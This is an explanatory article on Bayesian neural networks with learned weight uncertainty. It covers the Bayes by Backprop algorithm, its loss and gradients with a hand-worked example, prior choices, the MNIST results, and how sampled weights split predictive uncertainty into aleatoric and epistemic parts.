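# Bayesian neural networks with learned weight uncertainty: how they work, what they cost and the main alternatives

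## Why a network would hold a distribution over its weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Its prediction is the average of the predictions of many ordinary networks, each with weights drawn from that distribution. The prediction is confident where those networks agree and less confident where they disagree. Researchers have worked on the idea since the early 1990s. Bayes by Backprop, a version from 2015, stores two numbers for each weight, a mean and a standard deviation, instead of the one that an ordinary network stores.

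An ordinary, or deterministic, network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

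Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers in the training data, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training ends with a single set of weights.

Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015), which introduced Bayes by Backprop, illustrates the problem with an ordinary network fitted to noisy points from a wavy curve. Where there were no points, the network's predicted spread shrank to zero around a single curve, although the data allowed many.

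Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers built from ReLU units can become nearly certain about inputs unlike any they were trained on. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of these units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches one. If there are two classes and the gap is half the distance, confidence is 62% at distance 1, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

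The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights, so it covers practically any trained ReLU classifier. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only makes the overconfidence appear farther from the training data. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large and pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues responded by training networks to give low confidence on noise images. The Bayesian response is to use a distribution over weights instead of a single set.

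### Bayes' rule for weights

Given an input x and weights w, a network assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to each possible answer y. Multiply the probabilities it gives to the correct answers across the whole training set D, and the product is the likelihood, p(D|w): how probable the observed answers would be if w were the right weights. The prior, p(w), is the distribution assumed for the weights before any data are seen, often a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the two:

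p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the training data. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

The prior can matter a great deal. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the example of a virus test that is right 80% of the time, for an infection that 0.1% of people have. A positive result raises the probability of infection only to about 0.4%.

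Ordinary training uses the same ingredients and keeps one point. Maximum likelihood training looks for the weights with the highest p(D|w). In practice it minimises −log p(D|w), which is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification and amounts to squared error for regression with Gaussian noise of fixed size. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training looks for the peak of the posterior, so it adds −log p(w) to the loss. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, that extra term is

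−log p(w) = Σ wᵢ² / (2s²) + constant

which is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Practitioners know it as weight decay, or L2 regularisation. Anyone who trains with weight decay has in effect assumed a Gaussian prior, and a smaller s means a stronger penalty. In 2011 Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, described both kinds of training as special cases of a distribution over weights, one that puts all its probability on a single set. With a uniform prior the result is maximum likelihood; with a Gaussian prior it is weight decay. MAP training therefore has a prior but no spread, and the theorem about ReLU classifiers applies to it in full.

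A Bayesian network keeps the whole posterior and predicts with this integral:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The predictive distribution is the sum of the network's outputs under every possible set of weights, with each output multiplied by the posterior probability of those weights.

In the two-class example, the gap between the scores was 0.5 times the distance. Suppose that multiplier is instead uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Far from the data, each draw gives near-certainty for the first class if it is positive and for the second if it is negative. About 84% of draws are positive, so the averaged confidence in the first class levels off at about 84% as the distance grows.

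*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves the same behaviour for ReLU classifiers with a Gaussian over the weights. Far from the data, confidence approaches a limit below one that depends on the spread of the Gaussian. A distribution that is too narrow barely helps. In the example, reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit above 99.9999%.

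### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Both the evidence and the predictive integral run over every possible set of weights. One of the small digit classifiers that Blundell and colleagues trained has about 1.3 million weights, so trying just ten values for each would take 10 to the power of 1,300,000 forward passes. The integrals also have no closed-form solution, because the network's layers are non-linear.

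Every practical method approximates the posterior. Some methods draw samples from it with a Markov chain, a random walk through the space of weights. Variational methods, which include Bayes by Backprop, choose a simpler distribution q and adjust its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior.

"Close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

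KL[q‖p] = ∫ q(w) log( q(w) / p(w) ) dw

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a single weight, if q is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and p is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the integral works out to

KL[q‖p] = ln(s/σ) + (μ² + σ² − s²) / (2s²)

With s = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this comes to 1.93. Swapping the two distributions gives 59.7, so the KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on their order. Variational methods put q first. They cannot evaluate the divergence from q to the posterior directly because it contains the unknown evidence. Instead, they maximise a computable quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which leads to the same optimum.

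### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even if the right weights were known. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates it with the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading comes out slightly different, and taking more readings does not make the next one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data can reduce it. For example, a classifier trained on a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat has high epistemic uncertainty about cats, which more cat photographs would help reduce.

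In the predictive integral, p(y|x,w) captures aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of p(w|D) captures epistemic uncertainty. If two networks with weights drawn from p(w|D) both classify a photograph as 50% cat and 50% dog, the photograph is ambiguous. If one gives 99% cat and the other 99% dog, their average is still 50% for each, but the uncertainty comes from the weights. A deterministic network outputs only one distribution, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

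Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. If a model predicts house prices from floor area alone, the price differences between houses of equal size are noise. If location is added as an input, the model can learn to predict some of those differences. A posterior over weights also leaves out some epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro counts a badly chosen model as one source, and a distribution over the weights of one architecture does not represent doubt about the architecture.

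### How to score a prediction that comes with uncertainty

Five scores recur in comparisons of these methods.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs for which the most probable class is correct | 92 correct out of 100 is 92% |
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | Minus the natural log of the probability given to the true answer, averaged over inputs; lower is better | Giving the true class 80% costs 0.22; giving it 1% costs 4.61 |
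| Brier score | Squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth; lower is better | 80% cat and 20% dog for a photograph of a cat: 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of similarly confident predictions, weighted by group size; lower is better | 60 predictions at 90% confidence with 45 correct, and 40 at 60% with 24 correct: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 |
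| Out-of-distribution detection (AUROC) | How often an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | A digit classifier also sees pictures of clothes; at 0.95, the clothes get the higher uncertainty in 95% of random pairs |

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities. NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true answer approaches zero, so a few very confident errors can dominate it, while the Brier score has a maximum. The definition of the Brier score also varies. Valdenegro-Toro divides it by the number of classes, which would change the 0.08 in the table to 0.04.

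ECE measures calibration, or how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but a classifier can score well and still be useless. With ten equally common classes, one that always gives each class 10% has a perfect ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. The score also changes with the number of groups. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several metrics, because good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model behaves when the inputs change.

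### From 1992 to 2015

*A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars on both the weights and the outputs of a network. In a companion paper on classifiers, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), MacKay argued that the output should be averaged over the posterior. He proposed a simple approximation to this average that "moderates" the outputs of the single most probable network, and it improved performance.

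In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp arrived at a distribution over weights through data compression. They considered how to send a trained network, plus corrections for its errors, in as few bits as possible. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to send, but the noise makes the outputs less accurate, so the corrections take more. Each weight therefore gets its own mean and variance, and its description length is the KL divergence from its distribution to an agreed prior. Bayes by Backprop optimises essentially the same trade-off, which Hinton and van Camp could compute exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs.

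Neal's 1992 paper, *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, showed that a Markov chain method could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as one liked, without the Gaussian approximation. Neal's 1995 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, describes integration over the posterior as "computationally very demanding", and reports good results from large networks on small data sets.

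Eighteen years after Hinton and van Camp, Graves observed that variational methods for neural networks were still not widely used, which he attributed to the difficulty of solving the integrals by hand. He instead estimated the integrals from randomly drawn weights, a method that works for almost any network that gradient descent can train. On a speech recognition task, a network with a learned mean and variance for each of its 139,536 weights had a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for maximum likelihood. Graves also found that using the single most probable set of weights at test time worked well in place of averaging over the weight distribution. The learned variances therefore served mainly to prevent overfitting, and much less to express uncertainty.

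In Graves's method, the exact gradient for a weight's variance involves a second derivative of the loss, which takes a lot of computation, so Graves substituted the square of the first derivative. That substitution is exact only if the network models the data perfectly, and otherwise it biases the gradient. Blundell and colleagues' modified version, Bayes by Backprop, needs only the first derivatives that ordinary training already computes, and its gradient estimates are correct on average.

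The other change was to estimate the KL term from the same random weights, which removes the need for a closed-form formula and allows priors that are not Gaussian. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 2.04% when trained using Bayes by Backprop with a Gaussian prior, worse than the 1.88% from plain training. With a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian, the error fell to 1.32%, about the same as the 1.36% from dropout, which switches off random units during training.

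## How a mean and a standard deviation are learned for each weight

Bayes by Backprop approximates the posterior with q(w|θ), a product of Gaussians, one per weight. This treats the weights as independent of one another, which is called the mean-field assumption. The parameters θ are the means and standard deviations of the Gaussians. Training adjusts θ to minimize the KL divergence between q and the posterior, which requires a loss that leaves out the unknown evidence p(D).

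### From the posterior to a computable loss

The KL divergence is an average over weights drawn from q. With E_q standing for that average,

KL[q‖p(w|D)] = E_q[ log q(w|θ) − log p(w|D) ]

Bayes' rule gives log p(w|D) = log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log p(D). Substituting this and grouping the terms leads to

KL[q‖p(w|D)] = KL[q‖p(w)] − E_q[ log p(D|w) ] + log p(D)

The last term does not depend on θ, so dropping it leaves the minimum where it was. The rest is the training loss:

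F(θ) = KL[q‖p(w)] − E_q[ log p(D|w) ]

The first term, which Blundell and colleagues call the complexity cost, measures how far q is from the prior, whose formula is known. The second, which they call the likelihood cost, is the ordinary training loss averaged over networks with weights drawn from q.

The ELBO is −F(θ). Its name comes from rearranging the equation above:

log p(D) = −F(θ) + KL[q‖p(w|D)]

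A KL divergence is never negative, so −F(θ) is at most log p(D), the logarithm of the evidence. Raising −F(θ) narrows the gap between them, which is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. F alone is not enough to tell how close q is to the posterior, because log p(D) is unknown.

### The same loss as a code length

In Hinton and van Camp's compression problem, the receiver has the inputs and needs the correct answers. The sender and receiver have agreed on a network architecture and a prior. The sender draws one precise set of weights from q and transmits it in a code based on the prior. This message has length −log p(w) plus a constant for rounding. The sender then transmits the answers in a code based on the network's predictions, which adds a message of length −log p(D|w).

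Once the receiver has the inputs and answers, it can run the same training procedure to reconstruct q. From q and the weights, it can then work out which random bits the sender used to draw those weights. Together, these bits have length −log q(w|θ) plus the same rounding constant. Because the receiver recovers them too, Hinton and van Camp subtract their length from the total message length, which leaves F(θ) on average. Natural logarithms give the length in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

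Sending exact weights would take far more bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives the example of a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each. The weights alone take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as are needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10 without any network. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs.

Graves derived a test from this reading. If the total code is clearly shorter than a code that uses no network, the network has found regularities in the data rather than just memorising it. Blier and Ollivier ran a version of this test on MNIST digits with random labels. A network trained in the ordinary way memorised the labels, but with the variational loss, the code length settled at that of uniform guessing and the weights held no information. With the true labels, the code was shorter than the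 uniform one, and about half of it described the weights.

The variational code compressed poorly, though. It reduced the CIFAR-10 labels from 166 to 89.0 kilobits. Blier and Ollivier got 45.3 kilobits from an ordinary network by training it on the labels sent so far, using it to code the next block, and then retraining. This method never requires sending the weights. On MNIST, the variational code was more than five times as long as the incremental one. Blier and Ollivier suggest that such loose bounds might explain why variational training often falls short of the best test accuracy. The bound could be loose either because q is far from the posterior or because the prior assigns the data low probability.

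### One training step

The average over q in the likelihood cost has no formula for a real network, so Bayes by Backprop estimates it from random draws. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian, N(0,1), separately for each weight.
2. Compute σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) and w = μ + σε.
3. Run a forward pass with the weights w and compute f = log q(w|θ) − log p(w) − log p(D|w).
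4. Run ordinary backpropagation to get ∂f/∂w, the rate at which f changes with each weight.
5. Form the gradients for the two stored numbers:

   Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ

   Δρ = ∂f/∂w · ε / (1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ

6. Replace μ by μ − αΔμ and ρ by ρ − αΔρ, where α is the learning rate.

The algorithm stores ρ and computes σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), because a gradient step on σ itself could push it below zero. This function, known as softplus, is positive for every ρ. It gives σ = 0.0067 at ρ = −5 and σ = 0.69 at ρ = 0, and for large ρ it is almost equal to ρ. Softplus is still in use. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) start ρ between −5 and −4 in two of their experiments with Bayes by Backprop, so each weight begins with a standard deviation between about 0.007 and 0.018.

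Writing the draw as w = μ + σε is the step that makes the gradients correct. The difficulty is that θ determines the distribution from which the weights come, so changing θ changes the draws themselves. Once the randomness sits in ε, whose distribution does not depend on θ, a fixed ε turns w into an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. The derivative can then move inside the average:

∂/∂θ E_q[ f(w,θ) ] = E_ε[ ∂f/∂w · ∂w/∂θ + ∂f/∂θ ]

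The right-hand side is an average of quantities that a computer can calculate for any given ε. One draw of ε gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning that the average over all draws is the exact gradient of F. Researchers had already used this reparameterisation for models with random hidden units. Blundell and colleagues applied it to weights, which they note are easily a hundred times more numerous than the units.

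One backward pass is enough for both parameters because w = μ + σε. A small increase in μ raises w by the same amount, while a small increase in σ changes w by ε times that increase. Both gradients therefore use the same ∂f/∂w, which backpropagation computes anyway. For the ρ update, ∂f/∂w is multiplied by ε and by the slope of softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)). The remaining terms are simple formulas computed separately for each weight.

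Step 3 also estimates the KL term from the sampled weights, although an exact formula exists when q and the prior are both Gaussian. Blundell and colleagues tried both versions where they could and found that neither performed better.

### A step worked by hand

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w with the prior N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance. The model treats its one observation, y = 2, as a draw from N(w, 1). Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior in this case. The prior and the observation each have a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1. These add up to 2, so the posterior variance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.707. Because the two precisions are equal, the posterior mean is 1, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the observation of 2.

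Training starts at μ = 0.5 and ρ = −1 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the first draw is ε = 1. The calculation uses the closed-form KL divergence between Gaussians. For a prior with standard deviation 1, its gradient is μ with respect to the mean and σ − 1/σ with respect to the standard deviation.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | ln(1 + e⁻¹) | 0.313 |
| w | 0.5 + 0.313 × 1 | 0.813 |
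| Gradient of the data loss, (y − w)²/2, for w | 0.813 − 2 | −1.187 |
| Gradient for μ | −1.187 + 0.5 | −0.687 |
| Gradient for σ | −1.187 × 1 + 0.313 − 3.192 | −4.066 |
| Slope of softplus at ρ = −1 | 1 / (1 + e) | 0.269 |
| Gradient for ρ | −4.066 × 0.269 | −1.093 |
| New μ | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.687 | 0.569 |
| New ρ | −1 + 0.1 × 1.093 | −0.891 |
| New σ | ln(1 + e^(−0.891)) | 0.344 |

The mean has moved from 0.5 towards 1, and the standard deviation from 0.313 towards 0.707. The KL divergence from q to the exact posterior has fallen from 0.662 to 0.525.

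This model is also simple enough to check the theory. At the starting point, the exact loss F is 2.928 and −log p(D) is 2.266. The difference, 0.662, equals the divergence from q to the posterior, which matches the derivation.

The exact gradients of F are 2μ − 2 for the mean and 2σ − 1/σ for the standard deviation. At the start, they equal −1 and −2.566. The draw ε = 1 gave −0.687 and −4.066, while ε = −1 would have given −1.313 and −1.066. Averaging the gradients from these two draws gives the exact values, but in general only the average over all draws matches exactly. A single draw can give a gradient with the wrong sign. In this first step, any ε below about −1.47, which comes up 7% of the time, would have made σ smaller when the exact gradient would make it larger.

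Both exact gradients are zero at μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, so training would eventually settle around the exact posterior. q can match the posterior here because this model's posterior is Gaussian. In a real network, q can only approximate a non-Gaussian posterior as closely as independent Gaussians allow.

### What determines the final spread

In the gradients that Graves derived for Gaussian priors, the KL term contributes μ/s² to the gradient for each weight's mean μ, where s is the standard deviation of the prior. This is the gradient of ordinary weight decay, and *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the KL term as weight decay on the means.

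For the standard deviation, setting the gradient to zero gives

1/σ² = 1/s² + c

where c is the curvature of the data loss with respect to that weight, averaged over q. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves away from its best value. If small changes to a weight ruin the predictions, c is large and σ ends up small. If a weight has no effect on the predictions, c is zero, and q returns to the prior, with mean zero and standard deviation s.

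The data loss is a sum over training examples, so c grows with the amount of data. In the one-weight model, each observation adds 1 to c, so σ is 0.707 with one observation and about 0.1 with a hundred. The learned standard deviation represents epistemic uncertainty in the sense that it shrinks as data are added.

### A prior with two widths

A Gaussian prior creates a problem for weights that the network does not need. Such a weight adds nothing to the KL term if its Gaussian matches the prior, but sampling from such a wide distribution adds noise to the network's outputs. Narrowing the Gaussian around zero removes the noise but makes the KL term large. Hinton and van Camp had already pointed out that a single Gaussian is poorly suited to encoding the weights of a network when a few are large and many are near zero.

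Blundell and colleagues instead used a mixture of two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

p(w) = ∏ⱼ [ π N(wⱼ; 0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(wⱼ; 0, σ₂²) ]

Here π is the share of the wide component. The standard deviations σ₁ (wide) and σ₂ (narrow) are fixed and the same for all weights, unlike the σ learned for each weight. Blundell and colleagues tried setting π to ¼, ½ or ¾; σ₁ to 1, 0.37 or 0.14; and σ₂ to values between 0.0003 and 0.0025.

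Suppose the mixture prior has equal shares of two zero-mean Gaussians, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.0025. A weight held near zero, with μ = 0 and σ = 0.0025, has a KL divergence of about 5.5 nats from a plain N(0,1) prior and about 0.7 from the mixture. For a useful weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 1.9 nats from the plain prior and 2.6 from the mixture. The mixture therefore increases the KL penalty by 0.7 nats for each weight in use and reduces it by 4.8 for each one held near zero.

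With this mixture, the gradient of −log p(w) drops from about 189 at w = 0.01 to only 0.02 at w = 0.02, the same as from the wide component alone. The prior therefore pushes very small weights strongly towards zero and applies only mild weight decay to larger ones.

Under this prior, encoding each weight takes almost 0.7 nats even with the best-fitting Gaussian, because no single Gaussian can match a mixture. For a network of 2.4 million weights, that adds up to about 1.6 million nats, whereas encoding 50,000 digit labels without a network takes only 115,000 nats. The fixed part of this total does not affect the gradients, so training can still work. But a network with this prior fails the compression test that Graves proposed, however well it predicts.

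The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a mixture has no closed form, so this prior requires the sampled version of the loss. Hinton and van Camp earlier used a computable upper bound for their own mixture prior. *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) gives every weight its own learned probability of belonging to the wide component. That probability has an exact formula given μ and σ, which removes some of the randomness from the gradient.

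The settings of the prior vary between implementations. Valdenegro-Toro describes the Bayes by Backprop prior with default widths of 0.1 and 1.5, so its narrow component is about 40 times as wide as the widest narrow component that Blundell and colleagues tried. Two results published as Bayes by Backprop may therefore rest on very different assumptions about the weights. Valdenegro-Toro contrasts the prior, which constrains the weights throughout training, with their starting values, from which training can move them anywhere.

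### Why the prior stays fixed during training

The loss F also has a gradient with respect to the parameters of the prior, so gradient descent could adjust them too. Blundell and colleagues tried this and got worse results. They argue that the prior adapts much faster than q because it has only a handful of parameters and q has millions. Early in training, the prior comes to match the poor initial weights, and the KL term then penalises any move away from them. They instead chose the prior using validation data and kept it fixed.

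Graves had earlier done the opposite, resetting the mean and variance of the Gaussian prior to their optimal values after every update, and trained the most accurate network in that paper this way. But when Graves also learned the prior for networks with a single value per weight, the results were much worse. The phoneme error rate with weight decay rose from 27.4% with a fixed prior to 35.1% with a learned one. With a Laplace prior, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, it rose from 26.0% to 49.0%. Learning the prior is therefore not always harmful, but it can fail badly. The explanation from Blundell and colleagues is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

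### Sharing the KL term among minibatches

Networks train on minibatches, small random subsets of the data, with one update per minibatch. The likelihood cost divides naturally, because it is a sum over examples. The KL term belongs to the weights and appears only once in F, however many minibatches there are. Graves put this in terms of codes: the sender transmits the weights once for the whole data set, so each of M minibatches should carry 1/M of their cost:

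Fᵢ = (1/M) KL[q‖p(w)] − E_q[ log p(Dᵢ|w) ]

With 50,000 training images and minibatches of 128, M is 391. Adding the full KL term to every minibatch loss counts the prior 391 times per epoch. Many programs average the data loss over the examples in a minibatch instead of summing it. The correct factor for the KL term is then one divided by the number of training examples, here 1/50,000. Toure and Stephens use this form for MNIST.

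The shares need not be equal as long as they add up to one over an epoch, meaning one pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues reported good results with

πᵢ = 2^(M−i) / (2^M − 1)

for the i-th minibatch. These shares are unrelated to the π in the mixture prior. With four minibatches they are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. With 391, the first minibatch carries half of the KL term, the first ten carry 99.9%, and the share of the last is around 10⁻¹¹⁸. For nearly all of each epoch, then, training follows the data alone, after a short burst of regularisation at the start.

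Blundell and colleagues justified the scheme by saying that the prior should matter most at first, while the network has seen little data. That reasoning fits the first epoch best, but the scheme restarts in every epoch. The shares add up to the right total only for a fixed θ, and θ changes after each minibatch, so θ can take different values during training under this scheme than under the equal split. In practice, 2^M also exceeds the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers once M reaches 128. Computing the share as 2^(−i) / (1 − 2^(−M)) avoids this problem.

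Toure and Stephens do nearly the reverse. In their MNIST experiment, the weight of the KL term starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first 20 of 50 epochs. They are concerned that a large KL term early in training would pull q back to the prior before the network has learned anything. *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* kept the 2015 scheme only to make its comparison with Blundell and colleagues fair. Some software goes further and shrinks the whole term. *BayesDLL* (2023), a library for Bayesian deep learning, multiplies it by 0.001 by default, which changes the distribution that training aims for.

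### The MNIST experiment

Blundell and colleagues tested the algorithm on the MNIST digits, greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their networks had two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 ReLU units each and a softmax output for the ten digits. They left out convolutions, distorted copies of the images and other techniques known to improve results on MNIST.

They trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested on a separate 10,000. For Bayes by Backprop they averaged each gradient over 1, 2, 5 or 10 weight samples. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and dropout went through the same procedure. The test errors were:

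| Method | 400 units per layer (500,000 weights) | 800 units (1.3 million) | 1,200 units (2.4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

The two Bayesian rows differ only in the prior. At 1,200 units, the network with the Gaussian prior makes 204 errors and the one with the mixture prior makes 72 fewer, a difference of about four times its standard error. With the Gaussian prior, learning a standard deviation for every weight brought no gain over plain SGD at any size, and the error rose as the network got larger. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from the mixture prior.

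The comparison with dropout is much closer. The gap between 1.32% and 1.36% is four images out of 10,000, which could easily be due to chance. Blundell and colleagues called the performance comparable, "perhaps slightly better". In a separate test, they used a network of the same size from the end of training, instead of choosing one by its validation score, and its error was 1.24%. The choice of stopping point therefore made twice as much difference as switching from dropout to Bayes by Backprop.

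The mixture prior also had three settings to tune, and the search covered 27 combinations. Later experiments suggest that this tuning and the long training of 600 epochs mattered. Toure and Stephens repeated the set-up with 1,200 units and a prior with equal shares and widths of 1 and 0.0025, but they trained for only 50 epochs and did not search over priors. They report an error of 1.85%, about the same as plain SGD in 2015. The 2024 method with a learned probability for each weight had an error of 1.58% at this size, even though its settings were chosen on the test images, which tends to lower the reported error.

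The figures in the table are all error rates from 2015, and they don't measure whether the networks assigned the right confidence to their predictions. The task was also easy, and better kinds of network already existed. By 2018, Blier and Ollivier had an ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy on the same digits, which made less than half as many errors as the best network in the table.

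## How sampling the weights gives a prediction and its uncertainty

To make a prediction, a Bayesian network draws S complete sets of weights from q, runs one forward pass with each set, and averages the outputs:

p̄(y|x) = (1/S) Σₛ p(y|x,wₛ)

Each set of weights comes from the same formula as in training, w = μ + σε, with fresh random numbers ε. The average of the networks' predictions estimates the predictive integral, with the learned distribution q in place of the true posterior.

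A classifier should average the softmax probabilities from its weight samples. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that averaging the raw class scores changes the confidence and the calibration. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and two weight samples give the first class probabilities of 99% and 50%. The average probability is 74.5%, but averaging the scores and then applying softmax gives 91%.

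Measuring how much the individual outputs differ makes it possible to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Regression: splitting the variance

In regression, each sampled network predicts a value mₛ and often also a variance vₛ for the noise around it. The law of total variance splits the spread of the combined prediction into two parts:

Var[y|x] = (1/S) Σₛ vₛ + (1/S) Σₛ (mₛ − m̄)²

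Here m̄ is the average of the predicted values. The average noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted values is the epistemic part. If three samples predict 1, 2 and 3, each with a noise variance of 0.25, the aleatoric part is 0.25, the epistemic part is 0.67 and the total is 0.92.

Blundell and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on points from the curve

y = x + 0.3 sin(2π(x + ε)) + 0.3 sin(4π(x + ε)) + ε

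where ε is random noise. Because the noise also enters the sine terms, its effect depends on x. A small ε moves y by about 6.6 times its own size at x = 0, but by only 2.8 times at x = 0.25. They plotted the median prediction and the range containing the middle half of the predictions. With Bayes by Backprop, this range widened where there were no data, unlike the ordinary network's, because the sampled networks continued the curve in different ways. The plot shows the intended behaviour on one curve, but Blundell and colleagues did not measure whether the ranges had the right width. Networks with independent Gaussian weights can also miss uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data.

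The noise variance is hard to learn too, because the usual Gaussian loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance. Regions where the network predicts high noise therefore have little influence on training, so a poor fit there can persist.

The formula also ignores the shape of each prediction. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance can miss disagreement about where the peaks of a distribution are. For example, one weight sample might predict a single broad peak at zero, while another might predict two narrow peaks at −1 and 1. If the two predictions have the same mean and variance, the epistemic part is zero even though their shapes differ.

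### Classification: splitting the entropy

For classes, the usual measure of spread is entropy, H[p] = −Σ p ln p. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes gives ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits as follows:

H[p̄] = (1/S) Σₛ H[pₛ] + I

The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the entropy of p̄ leaves I, the mutual information between the label and the weights, which serves as the epistemic part. I equals the average KL divergence from the individual predictions to p̄, so it is zero only when all the samples give the same prediction.

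| Probability of the class in each weight sample | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same average, so a user who sees only the averaged prediction cannot tell them apart. The difference matters in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Choosing by total entropy would waste labels on ambiguous inputs such as the one in the second row. Choosing by mutual information favors inputs where the sampled networks disagree.

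### How the sampling error shrinks

The averaged prediction is unbiased for any S, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the predictions across weight samples divided by √S. If weights sampled from q give predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 equally often, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the standard error is 0.10 with 10 samples and 0.03 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forward passes, so the number of samples used in practice is a compromise between precision and computation.

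*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also shows that estimating mutual information from S samples gives a value that is too low on average, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/S. With one sample, the estimate is always zero because there are no other predictions to compare it with. In the example, where the correct value is 0.245, the estimate averages 0.127 with two samples and is about 0.02 too low with ten.

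The jackknife reduces the bias by recomputing the estimate with each sample left out in turn and extrapolating from the change. It needs no extra forward passes, but it is unreliable when S is small. For three draws of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it gives a total entropy of 0.80 nats, which is above the maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

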